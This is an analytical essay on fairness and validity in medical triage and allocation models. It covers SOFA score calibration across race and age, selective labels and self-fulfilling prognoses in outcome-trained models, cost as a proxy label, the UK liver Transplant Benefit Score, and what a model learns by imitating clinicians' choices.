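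The same patient would have stayed in the top group under New York's guideline, where that group includes scores up to 7, and under Maryland's, where it includes scores up to 8. The 2020 Pittsburgh policy could count kidney disease twice, because it added separate points for end-stage disease on top of any points for kidney function already in the SOFA score.

The kidney points may still be partly justified. According to Pharmacy Times (2026), intensive care patients with advanced chronic kidney disease are highly likely to need dialysis, which suggests a poor prognosis. But it takes data to establish whether a long-standing creatinine level of 2.5 lowers someone's chances as much as a sudden rise to 2.5 does. Using one scale for both treats them as equivalent without that data.

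### Equal scores, unequal prognosis

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died in intensive care had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived, counting a tie as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which drew on over 3 million admissions, reports a pooled AUROC of 0.77 for SOFA on the first day of intensive care.

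That is respectable for a sum of six small numbers, but modest for a tool that might decide who gets a ventilator. It was also measured across all intensive care patients, including many who were never in much danger, whereas triage would mostly involve choosing among very ill people. In Walsh's study of New York patients on ventilators during the spring of 2020, 40% of the top priority group survived, compared with 31% of the middle group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Tolchin's team cites research in which SOFA predicted deaths from COVID-19 lung failure less well than age alone.

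A score can also have a good AUROC when its relation to risk differs between groups. Suppose that 10% of the patients with a score of 5 die in one group and 15% in another. A higher score may still mean a higher risk of death within each group, so the AUROC could be the same in both, but a rule that treats all scores of 5 alike will treat unequal risks as equal. The score lacks calibration, which is the match between predicted risk and the actual death rate. SOFA isn't a probability, so the practical test is whether patients with the same score die at the same rate in each group.

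Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) ran that test in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*. They used 111,885 intensive care stays by Black and White patients at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015, and compared patients within the same hospital so that differences between hospitals would not drive the result. The median score was 4 in both groups, and nearly equal shares of stays fell in Pittsburgh's best band (66.9% for Black patients and 68.0% for White patients). But in that band, 2.7% of Black patients' stays ended in death, compared with 3.8% of White patients', and the odds of death within the same hospital were 35% lower for Black patients.

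In the worst band the odds were 22% lower. The pattern was less consistent in between. For scores of 9 to 11, the raw death rate was slightly higher among Black patients (26.2% against 23.8%), though that difference could be due to chance.

Kidney points seem to explain part of the gap. They predicted death less strongly in Black patients than in White patients, while clotting points predicted it more strongly. Black patients have higher creatinine on average at the same level of kidney function, and 20% of those in this sample had a history of kidney disease, compared with 12% of White patients. They were also nearly eight years younger on average, which would improve their chances of survival. But a difference remained after Miller's team adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis, and the team could not determine the cause from the data. The difference also remained among patients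 with no limits on their treatment, which matters because decisions to stop treatment affect who dies.

Other large studies had similar results. In a study of 113,158 patients, Ashana and colleagues (2021) had already found that SOFA overestimated Black patients' deaths relative to White patients', and Miller's team presents its own results as support for that finding. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (2021) found that SOFA and two other scores overpredicted deaths in every ethnic group, most notably among Black and Hispanic patients. In an earlier version of that study, SOFA's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.79 for White, Black and Hispanic patients, so it ranked patients about equally well within each of these groups.

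The evidence from COVID-19 patients is weaker than it looks. Tolchin's team studied 2,320 patients at Yale-New Haven and found that Black patients had about 1.5 times the odds of White patients of scoring 6 or more, after adjustment for age, insurance and existing illnesses. Roy and colleagues found the lower death rate among Black patients described earlier, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for age, SOFA and other factors (odds ratio 1.09, 95% interval 0.77 to 1.54). The Black patients had probably done better mainly because they were younger. The two papers cover nearly the same patients, from the same hospitals and months, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

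The evidence suggests that SOFA scores were inaccurate for Black patients in ordinary American intensive care before the pandemic. It is less clear that they were inaccurate for Black patients with COVID-19 once age is taken into account.

### Which repairs correct a fact?

Dropping creatinine from the score, or capping the points it can add, would also affect the scoring of people whose kidneys have just failed, for whom those points are a useful warning. For the patient with chronic kidney disease, a cap of 1 point would lower the total to 5 and restore the best band, but a cap of 2 would change nothing. Removing the kidney points would not by itself make equal scores mean equal risk, because the error in the clotting points runs in the opposite direction for Black patients.

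Miller's team tried a more direct correction on paper. They raised the cut-offs for Black patients by 2 points, which was what it took for Black and White patients who qualified for a bed to have equal odds of dying. In a severe shortage under the Pittsburgh bands, that would have moved 2,601 stays by Black patients, or 15.6%, into the group that gets treatment. The patient with chronic kidney disease and a score of 6 would get a ventilator if Black, but a White patient with the same disease and score would not. Hardly any of the clinicians in Heydari's survey would have accepted that difference.

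Calling all 2,601 misclassified, as Miller's team does, is also a problem. A hospital that knew everyone's true risk and admitted anybody with less than a 20% chance of dying would treat equal risks equally. But if the admitted patients in one group mostly had risks near 2%, and those in another mostly had risks near 10%, the two groups would still have different death rates. To make the rates equal, the hospital would have to admit people from the first group at risks that would keep someone from the second group out.

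People might want two different things from a severity score. One is that a given score, or the risk read from it, should mean the same for everybody. Ensuring this corrects a factual error, and someone who only wants to save the most lives should ask for it. The other is that the people who get beds should die at the same rate in every group. That is a rule about fairness, and mortality data can't show that it's the right one.

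The old equation for kidney function (eGFR) included a race term to allow for Black patients' higher average creatinine, but this could delay their treatment by making them look too healthy for a transplant list. SOFA uses creatinine with no such term, which can have the opposite effect: a Black patient may be denied a ventilator because they look too sick. So removing race doesn't work as a general rule for making scores fair. Its effect depends on what the score is used for, because looking sick helps patients in some cases and harms them in others.

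Adding age to SOFA improves its predictions of death without using race. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (2025) compared predicted with actual deaths among patients on life support. In the group the researchers used to build their model, SOFA alone predicted that 23.6% of Black patients and 22.9% of White patients would die. The actual figures were 20.5% and 25.9%. Adding age changed the predictions to 22.7% and 24.6%, which were closer for both groups but still too high for Black patients and too low for White patients. In a second group of patients, adding age improved the predictions for White, Black and Hispanic patients but made them worse for everyone else.

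As a factual correction, this is about as good as any available. But it moves older patients down the list, and Germany's annulled triage law would have forbidden doctors to consider age in itself. Someone can accept that age predicts death and still think it should not lower anyone's priority.

Adjusting for neighbourhood disadvantage makes sense as a response to unequal need, but it doesn't make SOFA a better predictor. The 2021 Pittsburgh policy took a point off for patients from deprived areas. Miller's team describes another proposal, called a reserve system, in which a hospital sets some beds aside for people from disadvantaged areas and ranks patients only within each category. Both measures help a poor White patient whose risk is scored correctly but not a wealthy Black patient whose risk is overstated. The fairness argument for them would hold even if the score were perfect. Miller's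 team makes the same distinction, noting that a rule can be fair between the individuals in an intensive care unit and still unfair between the communities they came from.

A weighted lottery gives some patients more tickets than others. For the earlier pair of patients with chances of 80% and 20%, handing out tickets in proportion to those chances gives an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, compared with 50% for a coin toss and 80% for always choosing the first patient. Tickets can also reflect disadvantage, or anything else people think relevant. But if the hospital takes the chances from a miscalibrated score, it will hand out the wrong share of tickets, though a misjudged patient will still have some chance of winning.

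### What simulations add

In *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care through Simulation*, Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) estimated how many lives depend on the choice of score by simulating triage on past cases. They used 3,707 admissions of patients on ventilators in Rochester, New York, from the first year or so of the pandemic. They assumed that there was one ventilator for every two patients and that anyone without one would die, then checked whether the patients assigned one in the simulation had survived in reality.

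A plain lottery saved 363 of every 1,000 patients. New York's three SOFA bands saved 376, ranking by the exact SOFA score saved 380, and ranking by age alone, youngest first, saved 392. New York's rule, with all its blood tests, therefore saved about 13 more lives per 1,000 than the lottery. In the published version of the study, Maryland's rule did slightly worse, saving between 8 and 9 more than the lottery. Ranking by age also saved the most years of life, so these data showed no trade-off between saving lives and saving years of life, which protocol writers had disagreed about.

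The results on race are harder to reconcile with the other studies. White patients in Rochester had slightly higher SOFA scores than Black patients, the reverse of Yale. Ranking by exact score gave ventilators to 52% of Black patients and 50% of White patients, while ranking by age gave them to 60% and 47%. Herington's team says its findings on race contradict those of an earlier simulation by Bhavani, Parker and colleagues, which included only COVID-19 patients. The team also re-ran the protocol from that simulation, which adds 3 points for severe chronic illness and uses broad age groups to break ties. Under that protocol, White patients in Rochester had lower age-adjusted survival than Black or Hispanic patients. Whether a score puts one group at a disadvantage evidently depends on who is in the hospital, so a disparity measured at Yale can't be used to predict the size, or even the direction,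 of the one in Rochester.

Herington's simulation left out reassessment, the step where Walsh's team found the most problems. They retrospectively applied New York's guideline to 674 patients in one hospital system during the worst 15 days of spring 2020. On average, 164 patients would have been left without a ventilator, nearly all because the guideline took away one they were already using. In reality, 44% of those patients survived, compared with 35% of the new patients who would have received the ventilators. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = .06), but under a rule meant to save the most lives, the patients who receive the ventilators should have the higher survival rate.

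Much of the harm came from how the guideline used the score. Nearly half of those who lost out had been on a ventilator for a week or more and had a middling SOFA score, or a low one that wasn't improving. About 61% of these patients had survived. When Walsh's team sorted the lowest priority group by the current score instead, only 25% of those who lost out had actually survived, though about 24 more people lost out in total. Both versions used the same score, so the drop in the share of survivors who lost out came entirely from the change in the rule. Neither version made racial disparities worse.

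### What SOFA-2 changes and leaves

In October 2025 Ranzani's team published the first update of the score in nearly 30 years. A panel of 60 experts proposed new definitions, and the researchers tested them on 3.34 million admissions to 1,319 intensive care units in nine countries. The panel treated organ dysfunction as something to be scored by agreed criteria "rather than a precise biological truth". When the data conflicted with the experts' view of what the score should describe, the protocol gave their view priority over predicting death. The AUROC rose only from 0.77 to 0.79, with overlapping margins of error, and the researchers say that better prediction was not necessarily the aim.

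SOFA-2 still assigns 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems and adds them up. It still gives points for treatment, but the updated list includes high-flow nasal oxygen and machines that support the heart. When a drug is unavailable or staff have decided against it, they can now use blood pressure instead, so a drug shortage no longer makes a patient look healthier.

The new drug thresholds can change a patient's priority under an old protocol. A moderate dose of noradrenaline, 0.15 µg per kg per minute, used to give 4 points and now gives 2. A patient with 3 points from other organs would therefore go from 7 to 5 and move into Pittsburgh's best band without any change in their condition. In the American data that Ranzani's team re-scored, 40% of patients had a lower total under SOFA-2, typically by 3 points, and 11% had a higher one. A model trained on old scores and then given new ones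 would have the same problem as the old protocol.

Little has improved for patients with chronic kidney disease. The patient with a steady creatinine of 2.5 still gets 2 points. Someone on long-term dialysis now gets the full 4, so 2 more points put them in the second band. Hincapié-Osorno, Jaimes and Bouma (2026), in *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress*, welcome the dialysis rule because hospitals used to score such patients inconsistently. Consistency helps research, but in triage it would put dialysis patients at the same disadvantage everywhere. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* (2026) points out that the decision to start dialysis may also vary between hospitals. Lobo's team says the new instructions distinguish long-standing problems from sudden deterioration, but *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score*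 (2026) criticises the framework for blurring the two, and the scoring table supports that criticism in the case of dialysis.

Ranzani's team did not check whether the new score works equally well for different groups. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* (Ellen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) did, using data from 64,015 patients at a Boston hospital. It found no significant difference in AUROC between patients of different recorded races, and only modest differences in calibration. However, the hospital had no recorded race for 14% of the patients, and those patients died at nearly twice the overall rate. If they were disproportionately from one group, knowing their race could change the findings.

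Age made a much larger difference. The AUROC was 0.85 for patients under 45 and 0.72 for those aged 75 and over. At a score of 10, 19% of the younger group and 25% of the older group died. A hospital that ranked patients by SOFA-2 alone would therefore slightly favour older patients compared with one that ranked them by actual risk, which some people would call an error and others would welcome.

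Hincapié-Osorno and colleagues raise a broader objection. Nearly 89% of the data behind SOFA-2 came from high-income countries. They describe two patients who both score 8. One is in a well-equipped hospital. The other reached a district hospital after a two-day delay, and it has no free intensive care bed and few drugs to support blood pressure. The patients' organs may be in the same state, but the second patient is much more likely to die. A triage officer needs to know the chance of survival with the treatment actually available, and can't get that from an organ score alone.

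## How do past decisions shape the outcomes a model learns from?

To estimate a patient's chance of survival with the treatment actually available, a developer could set organ scores aside and train a model on what happened to earlier patients. Training on outcomes instead of decisions doesn't by itself remove value judgments, however. People rarely dispute whether a patient died, which makes death an appealing label, but whether someone dies in intensive care depends partly on what the staff did, which depended partly on what they thought was worth doing. Someone also has to choose which outcome the model should predict, and that choice can favour one group of patients over another.

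### Deaths that follow from a decision

Suppose 100 patients have the same condition, and 30% of them would survive with full treatment. Doctors pick 80 of them at random and withdraw life support, and all 80 die. The other 20 get full treatment, and 6 survive. The hospital's records now show 6 survivors among 100 patients, so a model fitted to those records will predict a 6% chance of survival for the next patient. That forecast is accurate if the hospital keeps withdrawing life support from four patients in five. But a triage officer wants to know the patient's chance of survival with full treatment, which is still 30%.

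The recorded survival rate mixes two different things:

P(survived) = P(treated) × P(survives if treated) + P(not treated) × P(survives if not treated) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.06

The triage officer needs only the 0.3. Collecting more records wouldn't help, because a million patients treated the same way would also show 6%.

Computer scientists call this the problem of selective labels. Every patient has one outcome with continued treatment and another without it, but the record can show only the outcome of the option the doctors chose. About 24 of the 80 would have lived, but nobody can tell which 24, because they look the same in the data as the other 56.

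Some doctors withdraw life support because they expect the patient to die whatever they do, and others because they expect the patient to survive with disabilities so severe that the patient wouldn't want to go on living. In the second case, the death reflects a judgment about which lives are worth prolonging, but it is recorded with the same code as a death from the disease.

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) reports that withdrawal of life support is the main cause of death among patients in a coma after a cardiac arrest who survive the first 24 hours. A poor prognosis leads doctors and families to stop treatment, and the patient then dies whether or not the prognosis was right. The prognosis is a self-fulfilling prophecy because it leads to actions that make it come true.

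Mertens's team points out that doctors learn from being too hopeful but not from being too gloomy. When they are too hopeful, they see a patient who never recovers an acceptable life, and they remember it. But a patient given too gloomy a prognosis dies as predicted, so the doctors have no reason to think they were wrong. Over time this could push them towards pessimism.

New tests can inherit the mistakes of old ones. One established test checks whether the brain responds to stimulation of a nerve. Its estimated false positive rate is 7.7%, so it wrongly predicts a poor outcome for about 1 in 13 of the patients who could have done well. If doctors stop treatment because of that test, and researchers then check a new machine-learning method against the resulting deaths, the new method will appear correct when it repeats the old test's errors. Hiding the new method's results from the doctors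 stops it from influencing the deaths directly, but doesn't prevent this problem. A review that Mertens's team cites found that only 9 of 73 studies reported hiding the results.

### Why good accuracy can hide harm

Checking a model's accuracy once it is in use can fail to reveal such problems. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients while its AUROC, the measure of how well it ranks them, stays the same or goes up.

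Suppose a hospital ventilates everyone who needs it, and a model sorts these patients into a stronger group and a weaker group of 100 each. On a ventilator, 60% of the stronger group and 30% of the weaker group survive. If the hospital starts ventilating only the stronger group, survival in the weaker group falls to 10%, and 20 more people die. The model's AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.77 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

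The proof covers a deliberately simple case in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, and the share of patients with that feature stays the same. The hospital then treats only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, which changes the treatment of exactly one of the two groups. If treatment helps both groups and the hospital reserves it for the patients with the better outlook, the AUROC can't fall, however well or badly the model ranked patients in the old data. A good result on past records therefore doesn't protect against harm.

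The same change in AUROC can mean opposite things, depending on what the hospital did before:

| Whom the hospital treats under the model | If it used to treat everyone, a higher AUROC means | If it used to treat no one, a higher AUROC means |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |

A lower AUROC reverses each entry. A hospital could therefore abandon a helpful model because its accuracy had dropped.

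Real intensive care units treat some patients and not others, for many reasons at once, and van Amsterdam's team leaves such cases to later work. The theorem shows that a model can be both accurate and harmful, but not how common such models are. In the team's simulations, they appeared with treatment effects of ordinary size, and the AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

The definition of harm also needs care in a crisis, because it compares patients with how they would have done under the old policy. In a real shortage, treating everyone is no longer possible, so any rule will harm somebody in this sense. A rule should instead be judged by whether another would have lost fewer lives, or lost them more fairly, and the AUROC can't show that either. In the paper's own example, a medical centre chooses a poor rule. It wants to give fewer cancer patients palliative radiotherapy, so it keeps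 the treatment for those with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre treats the patients who gain least.

Calibration gives more warning. In the ventilator example, the model predicted 30% survival for the weaker group and only 10% survived, a gap that anyone comparing the two numbers would notice. Van Amsterdam's team proves that if a model is well calibrated both before and after its introduction, either treatment stayed the same or it changed only for patients to whom it made no difference. But a helpful model loses its calibration too. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and steroids and the pressure holds, the model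 will seem to have overestimated the risk.

The warning disappears once developers retrain the model on the new data, because the model will then predict 10% survival for the weaker group, and 10% will survive.

Balcarcel's team traces such a loop in a hypothetical example about ECMO, the machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital withholds ECMO and the patient dies. The hospital treats similar patients the same way for five years. When developers retrain the model in 2025, it predicts a 0% chance for these patients. ECMO may have improved a great deal in the meantime, but the hospital has no data that would show it.

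The original 9% estimate may have been accurate. A cut-off of 8% would have allowed this patient to have ECMO, and medical facts alone don't make 10% the right cut-off. The retrained model's 0% estimate looks like a medical finding, but it results from someone's choice of cut-off.

### When "futile" becomes a statistic

Doctors often justify such a line by calling treatment below it futile. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) separates two meanings of the word. Treatment may be futile because it is very unlikely to work, or because the life it would preserve seems too poor. Philosophers would call futility a thick concept because it both describes and evaluates. Under the first meaning, somebody has to decide how unlikely is too unlikely, and Prince's team calls thresholds such as 1% or 0.1% arbitrary. A patient who will otherwise certainly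 die may reasonably want a 1% chance. Doctors also sometimes tell families that treatment is futile when the real reason for not giving it is that it costs too much.

All these judgments can affect mortality figures. When doctors consider treatment for a condition futile, they stop it, more patients die, and the higher death rate seems to confirm that treatment was futile. If a committee later looks for an objective threshold in this data, the death rates will reflect the earlier judgments but won't show the reasons for them.

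Prince's team still thinks AI could help. Doctors often predict survival badly near the end of life, so more accurate forecasts would help people apply a threshold more reliably once they have agreed on one. Software could also show a family and a medical team whether they disagree about the prognosis or about what makes life worth living. When patients can't speak for themselves, relatives and other surrogates misjudge their wishes in a third to a half of cases. A model trained on a patient's writings and records might do better, though this remains a proposal. Prince's team doesn't want software to set the threshold and would leave the final decision to doctors or courts.

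The argument about accuracy is weaker than the one about clarifying disagreements. Researchers usually show that a model predicts better than doctors by comparing both sets of predictions with recorded deaths. If many of those deaths came after doctors withdrew treatment, the model may be more accurate partly because it is good at predicting those decisions.

### Can weighting repair the record?

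To limit self-fulfilling prophecies, Prince's team proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. In the example of the 100 patients, each of the 80 would count as less than one patient. At half weight, estimated survival is 6 / (20 + 40) = 10%. At a tenth, it is 6 / (20 + 8), or about 21%. Only a weight of zero gives the correct 30%, but the estimate then rests on 20 patients, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. Mertens and colleagues recommend leaving affected cases out entirely, but acknowledge that too little data may remain.

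Even a weight of zero gives the right survival rate here only because the doctors chose at random. Suppose instead that 50 of the 100 patients have a 50% chance of surviving with full treatment and the other 50 have a 10% chance, so the average is still 30%. Doctors continue treatment for 40 of the stronger patients, of whom 20 live, and for 10 of the weaker ones, of whom 1 lives. Ignoring everyone else gives 21 / 50 = 42%, which is too high because the doctors mostly kept treating the patients who were more likely to survive.

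The better repair gives extra weight to treated patients from groups that rarely got treatment. Doctors treated one in five of the weaker patients and four in five of the stronger ones, so each treated weaker patient counts five times and each treated stronger patient counts 1.25 times. The estimate is (1 × 5 + 20 × 1.25) / 100 = 30%. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, and Balcarcel's team lists it among the methods for predicting what would happen under a particular treatment.

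But a sixth of that estimate depends on a single survivor. If none of the ten weaker patients had lived, the estimate would have been 25%, and if two had lived, 35%. If the doctors had treated none of the weaker patients, there would have been no outcomes from that group to weight. The method also requires the records to contain the information the doctors used to tell the groups apart, and electronic records often leave out the reasons for a decision. If a doctor stopped treatment because of how a patient looked that morning and didn't record it, weighting the recorded data can't correct for it.

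Prince's team claims only that, with down-weighting, AI predictions might be no more self-fulfilling than doctors' own. That seems about right, because down-weighting could keep a model from learning too much from deaths it helped to cause, but it is harder to correct for deaths that followed from doctors' decisions before the model existed.

Better data may exist in countries where doctors rarely withdraw life support, and Mertens and colleagues suggest working with hospitals there. Those hospitals may also have fewer resources or weaker intensive care, in which case their survival rates wouldn't transfer directly. Van Amsterdam's and Balcarcel's teams both favour trials that randomly assign units or clinicians to work with or without a model. Such a trial can show whether the model improves outcomes, but if clinicians in both arms stop treating the same kind of patient, it can't show how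 those patients would have fared if treatment had continued.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

Even if every patient had received full treatment, a developer would still have to choose an outcome to predict. A well-known example of a bad choice comes from outside intensive care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied commercial software that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help, such as a dedicated nurse (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019). The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, because its developers expected sicker people to cost more and billing data made costs easy to measure.

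Obermeyer's team compared 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software scored patients by their predicted costs. It didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The team estimated that selecting equally sick patients from both groups would have raised the share of qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

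The team then trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The software's manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it found that a label combining health and costs reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. In a letter, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, to either show that the product didn't discriminate or stop using it.

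The original model's spending forecasts would have suited an insurer predicting its bills, but hospitals used them to decide who needed care. The number of chronic conditions is a closer measure of need, but it includes only diagnosed conditions, so people with poor access to care may still look too healthy. The sickest patients also aren't always the ones a nurse can help most. A hospital has to decide whether its programme is for those who are worst off or those who would benefit most, and the label it chooses for the model to predict will commit it to one of these priorities.

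### Five years of life after a liver transplant

In Britain, people have argued openly about which outcome an allocation formula should predict. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, has used a formula to offer most livers from brain-dead donors to named adults anywhere in the country. According to the charity British Liver Trust, the service considered three goals: need, which means treating the sickest first; utility, which means choosing whoever will live longest after the operation; and benefit, which means choosing whoever will gain the most extra life. The service chose benefit, and the charity notes that each goal would lead to a different person being offered the liver.

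Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe the two outcome models behind the formula. One predicts survival on the waiting list and the other predicts survival after a transplant. The Transplant Benefit Score is the difference between them over a fixed period:

Score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without it

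Five years is 1,826 days, so nobody can gain more than that. A 30-year-old who would live another 35 years with a new liver gets no more credit for those years than a 65-year-old who would live another ten.

Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, calculated scores from the records of 1,808 patients at the Scottish transplant unit, combined with synthetic data. Patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 had equally severe liver disease. Median predicted survival after a transplant was also nearly the same, at 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger. But without a transplant it was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger, so the older group's median score was 1,317 and the younger group's was 706.

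Some older patients could reach a score likely to bring a liver offer before they were ill enough to join the waiting list, while many younger patients had to become critically ill first. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues go further in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* and argue that some younger patients seem unable to get a liver however ill they are. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger people were waiting 156 days longer on average than people over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that the system was saving lives.

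Measuring survival over a longer period would change the ranking. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients who had transplants with patients who didn't, over a period long enough to find life expectancies of more than 12 years. The gain was 4.9 years for patients under 30, 6.4 years at ages 30 to 49, 6.3 years at 50 to 69, and 3.7 years at 70 and over. The older groups no longer had the advantage, but counting more years wouldn't necessarily put the youngest first. The comparisons weren't randomised, so the patients who got livers may have differed in other ways.

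If the British predictions are right, favouring older patients makes sense for someone who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible over the next five years. Attia's team notes that death rates evened out across age groups after the scheme began, and that short-term deaths on the waiting list fell. But someone who thinks a 30-year-old has more to lose will object to the five-year limit even if the predictions are accurate.

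But Attia's team also doubts their accuracy, because of short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data. Selective labels could be one source of bias. A patient's survival without a transplant can be observed only until they get one, and before 2018 each centre gave livers to the patients it thought most in need. If doctors were quick to transplant young patients who were getting worse, the young patients who stayed on the list would make waiting look safer than it was.

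The scheme's overall results are not clear-cut. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill within a year of joining the list before the scheme, compared with 6% to 12% in the years after it began. The pandemic fell in the middle of that later period. The report also records a change that was not based on the data alone. When statisticians re-estimated the formula in 2022, being a hospital inpatient was a statistically significant predictor for patients without cancer. In May 2023, after discussions in two committees, the service set the weight for being an inpatient to zero.

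Patient groups wanted larger changes. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) asked for a review of the age weighting and for independent experts to check the calculation. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties. In its September 2025 statement *NLOS*, the charity backed a review committee's draft recommendations to stop using age as an unadjusted variable, to score patients by need, and to let them appeal.

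The committee also recommended including quality of life in the measure of need, which PSC Support welcomed. Disability advocates had fought to keep quality of life out of ventilator triage, where a low expected quality of life after treatment could count against a patient. Under the committee's recommendation, a low quality of life while waiting would count in the patient's favour. A developer who added quality of life to a model would have to decide whether a low value should raise or lower a patient's priority.

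The committee finished its work by the end of 2025. In *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced that the service would now implement the review. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* page still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the method for matching livers to patients, and no replacement seems to have started by December.

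## What does a model learn when it copies clinicians' choices?

A developer who distrusts recorded outcomes, or can't decide which one to predict, could train a model to copy experienced clinicians, who already weigh survival, need and fairness in their work. The model will also copy their mistakes, and where clinicians disagree, the developer still has to decide whose answer the model gives.

### How imitation works

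The training data are pairs. Each pair holds a patient's record as it stood at the time, x, and the action that a clinician took, a. The model turns a record into a probability for every possible action, q(a | x), and a computer adjusts the model to make this loss as small as it can over all the pairs:

Loss = −Σ ln q(aᵢ | xᵢ)

The model is trained with the same loss that developers use for predicting deaths, with the clinician's action in place of the outcome. Suppose many clinicians see identical records, and a share s of them chooses patient A over patient B. If q is the model's probability for A, the average loss is −s ln q − (1 − s) ln(1 − q), which is smallest when q = s. When 60% choose A, a model that outputs 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67, and one that outputs 0.9 has a loss of 0.98. With enough data, the model's probability for each action therefore approaches the share of clinicians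 who chose it.

The formula doesn't include clinicians' reasons. One clinician may choose A after thinking hard about fairness, another because they misread B's chart, and a third because B was rude. Each choice adds the same term, −ln q(A), to the loss. If most clinicians make the same mistake, a model that repeats it has a lower loss than a model that avoids it.

### Two patients and a hundred clinicians

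In a new example, two patients need the same ventilator. Patient A is 80, has a 70% chance of surviving, and would live another 8 years if saved. Patient B is 30, has a 55% chance, and would live another 50 years. A hundred clinicians all have these facts right, but they choose differently. Sixty choose A because they want the best chance that somebody survives. The other forty choose B because they want the most expected years of life, and B's 0.55 × 50 = 27.5 years exceed A's 0.70 × 8 = 5.6.

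A model fitted to these choices gives A a probability of 60%. Software that has to make a single recommendation usually picks the most likely action, so it will recommend A every time, and would do so even if the clinicians had split 51 to 49. The probability still reflects the choices of the other forty clinicians, but those choices have no effect on who gets the ventilator.

The software could instead sample from the fitted probabilities, choosing A six times in ten and B four times in ten. The table compares the options over 100 such pairs, assuming that whoever doesn't get the ventilator dies.

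| How the software chooses | Agreement with a randomly chosen clinician | Survivors | Years of life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest action (A) | 60% | 70 | 560 |
| Sampling, 60% A and 40% B | 52% | 64 | 1,436 |
| Always B | 40% | 55 | 2,750 |

The sampling row also shows what would happen without software if a different clinician, picked at random, decided each case. Compared with that, always choosing A saves 6 more people but 876 fewer years of life, a large change of policy for a system that is supposed to copy current practice. Always choosing A also agrees with clinicians most often, so a developer who tests both versions and keeps the one with the higher agreement will keep the one that drops the minority view.

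Sampling leaves the choice to chance, which none of the hundred clinicians wanted. Even someone who favours weighted lotteries might object that the weights here would come from the opinions of the staff who happened to be in the data, not from the patients' prospects or needs. Sampling also repeats errors as often as clinicians made them. If 3 clinicians in 100 misread a chart, the software will act on that misreading 3 times in 100. Picking the most likely action removes those three errors, but it also removes the forty principled choices, because the probabilities don't show whether a less common choice was a mistake or a conviction.

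Software could also display the split and leave the decision to the triage officer.

Retraining can shrink the minority further. If a quarter of the forty follow the recommendation against their own view, the next batch of records will show 70 choices in 100 for A. Nothing in those records will show that ten clinicians gave way. (Whether anyone could work back from such choices to the principles behind them is a separate problem.)

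### Which decisions a crisis model would copy

Few clinicians have rationed ventilators under a formal protocol, so a developer would find very few records of such decisions to train a model on. The likely substitutes are emergency triage levels, ordinary admissions to intensive care, and orders that limit treatment, but clinicians made all of these decisions under different norms.

More than 70% of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which sorts patients from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. The lower levels only partly reflect danger, because nurses separate levels 3 to 5 by how many tests and treatments they expect a patient to need (ACEP Now, *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage*, 2023).

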